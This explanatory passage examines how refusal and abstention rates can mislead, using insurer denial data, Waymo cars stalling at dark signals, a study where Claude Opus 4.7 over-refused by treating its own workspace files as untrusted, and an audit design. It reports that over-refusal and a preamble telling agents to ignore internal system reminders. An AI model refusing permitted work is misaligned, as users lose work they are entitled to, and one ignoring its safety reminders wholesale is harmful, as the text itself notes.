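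UnitedHealthcare's figures also show how an overall rate can hide a change. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the insurer denied 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Yet the insurer's denial rate for all requests barely moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%, because post-hospital care made up a small share of them. An overall refusal rate can hide a rise in one type of case in the same way, although a denial is a decision and a refusal is an abstention. The report also found that the rise in post-hospital denials coincided with several projects to automate reviews, though this doesn't establish that the projects caused it.

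### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion.

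Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. City dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

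The task was not contradictory. Requests rose because the environment had changed, so the case is an analogy for how a company responds to a sudden increase in abstentions. Waymo announced an update to let its cars cross dark signals "more decisively". On its own, that phrase could mean lowering the threshold for crossing.

Waymo's filing describes a better approach. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars information they previously lacked and should reduce the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it is more likely to notice them. This is Waymo's own account, and a stronger test would compare the crossings the cars now make without a request with those that remote staff used to check.

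The case also shows that stopping isn't always safe. Unlike a refused expense claim, which can wait until Monday, a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic, including ambulances.

### Needless refusals

Many refusals are worth eliminating. For example, the company should fix the bug that blanks the amount on every invoice in euros, because the refusals it causes help nobody. Over-refusal by language models is a similar problem, and even the best agents can have it.

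In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents build machine-learning models for tasks such as classifying images and forecasting electricity data. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted third-party code, refused to modify them without a malware check, and made no progress. The researchers therefore told every agent, in a preamble to its instructions, that the files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal system reminders suggesting otherwise.

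In the main experiment, Opus 4.7 refused in one of 35 runs and had the highest overall score of the seven agents. The researchers say only that the earlier refusals were occasional, so the preamble's effect is hard to measure. One refusal in 35 runs is about 3%, but it is also consistent with a true rate as high as 15%.

Telling the agent in the preamble who owns the files gives it a missing fact, like telling Waymo's cars about the blackout. Telling it to ignore reminders to the contrary was reasonable here because the researchers had supplied the files themselves. But if a company copied that sentence into every agent's instructions, the agents would also fail to refuse when they should, in a workspace that did contain malicious code.

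Removing needless refusals can make the warning stronger. If 5% of tasks are contradictory, then for the average agent in AgentAbstain, cutting wrongful refusals from 10% of sound tasks to 1% would raise the chance that a refusal means the task is contradictory from 18% to 68%. The company would also have fewer refusals to read.

A general instruction to refuse less may instead reduce refusals of both kinds of task. Suppose both rates fall by nine tenths, from 41% to 4.1% on contradictory tasks and from 10% to 1% on sound ones. A refused task still has an 18% chance of being contradictory, but the agent now refuses only about two out of 50 contradictory tasks, down from about 20. The overall abstention rate falls to about 1.2%, compared with 3% after the targeted fix, so a manager who judged the two changes by the number of refusals would wrongly choose the general instruction.

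### An audit of a rise in coverage

When a company reports that its system now answers more cases, an auditor can check whether the system has improved or has only stopped abstaining. The auditor needs data that the company must start collecting before the change.

The log should contain the threshold, coverage and selective risk for each period, and the confidence score for each case. If coverage rises while the threshold and selective risk stay the same, probably either the system has improved or the cases have become easier. If coverage rises because someone lowered the threshold, the auditor should calculate the error rate on the newly answered cases. Coverage should be measured as a share of all cases received, so that nobody can raise it by leaving out unfinished ones.

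An overall rate isn't enough, as UnitedHealthcare's denial rates show. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply. The expense company could do the same for each office and type of expense. It should also look for sharp falls, because if refusals in a category suddenly stop, the company may have lost a warning.

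Next, the auditor should label a random sample of the cases that the system used to refuse. The company can identify them by running the old version in the background and recording what it would have refused. Sampling only these cases takes far fewer labels. At 95% coverage, the error rate on all answers is 4.5%, and an auditor would need about 300 labels for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 2%. On the formerly refused cases, the error rate is 50%, so four or more errors in a sample of 20 would be strong evidence of suppression. A system with a true error rate of 2% would produce four or more errors in fewer than one in 1,000 audits, and a system with a rate of 50% would produce fewer than four in about one in 800.

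Who labels the sample matters as much as its size. If the company has deleted the second office's labels and only clerks from the first office check the sample, they will agree with about 98% of the answers. The auditor should therefore ask a clerk from each office to label every sampled claim, without seeing the system's answer or each other's. If the clerks' decisions are as predictable as the labels on routine claims, the results would be roughly as follows:

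| Why coverage rose | Clerk from the sending office disagrees with the system | Clerk from the other office disagrees with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both offices adopted one policy | 2% | 2% |
| The system learned which office sent each claim | 2% | 98% |
| The company deleted one office's labels | 50% | 50% |
| The company lowered the threshold | 50% | 50% |

The second row counts as a repair only if each office may keep its own rule. The auditor can tell the last two rows apart by grouping the same labels by clerk. After a deletion, clerks from one office agree with nearly every answer, and clerks from the other agree with almost none.

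An agent without a confidence score needs a different check. The company can keep a fixed set of task pairs, each with one sound task and one contradictory task, as AgentAbstain does, and run them before and after each change to the model, its instructions or its software. A good change reduces refusals of the sound tasks and leaves refusals of the contradictory ones unchanged. The company should keep these tasks out of the training data, or the agent may learn to refuse only the contradictory tasks in the set.

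Finally, the company should record who resolved each conflict, when, on what authority and what they changed. Deleting the second office's labels would be a proper repair if the finance director had approved the first office's rule and told the second office to follow it. The system's coverage and error rate would be the same if nobody had approved the deletion, so the auditor needs the record to tell the two cases apart. The record also lets the auditor account for the missing refusals. If 1,000 refusals have disappeared and the recorded decisions and bug fixes explain 400, the sample for relabelling should come from the other 600.
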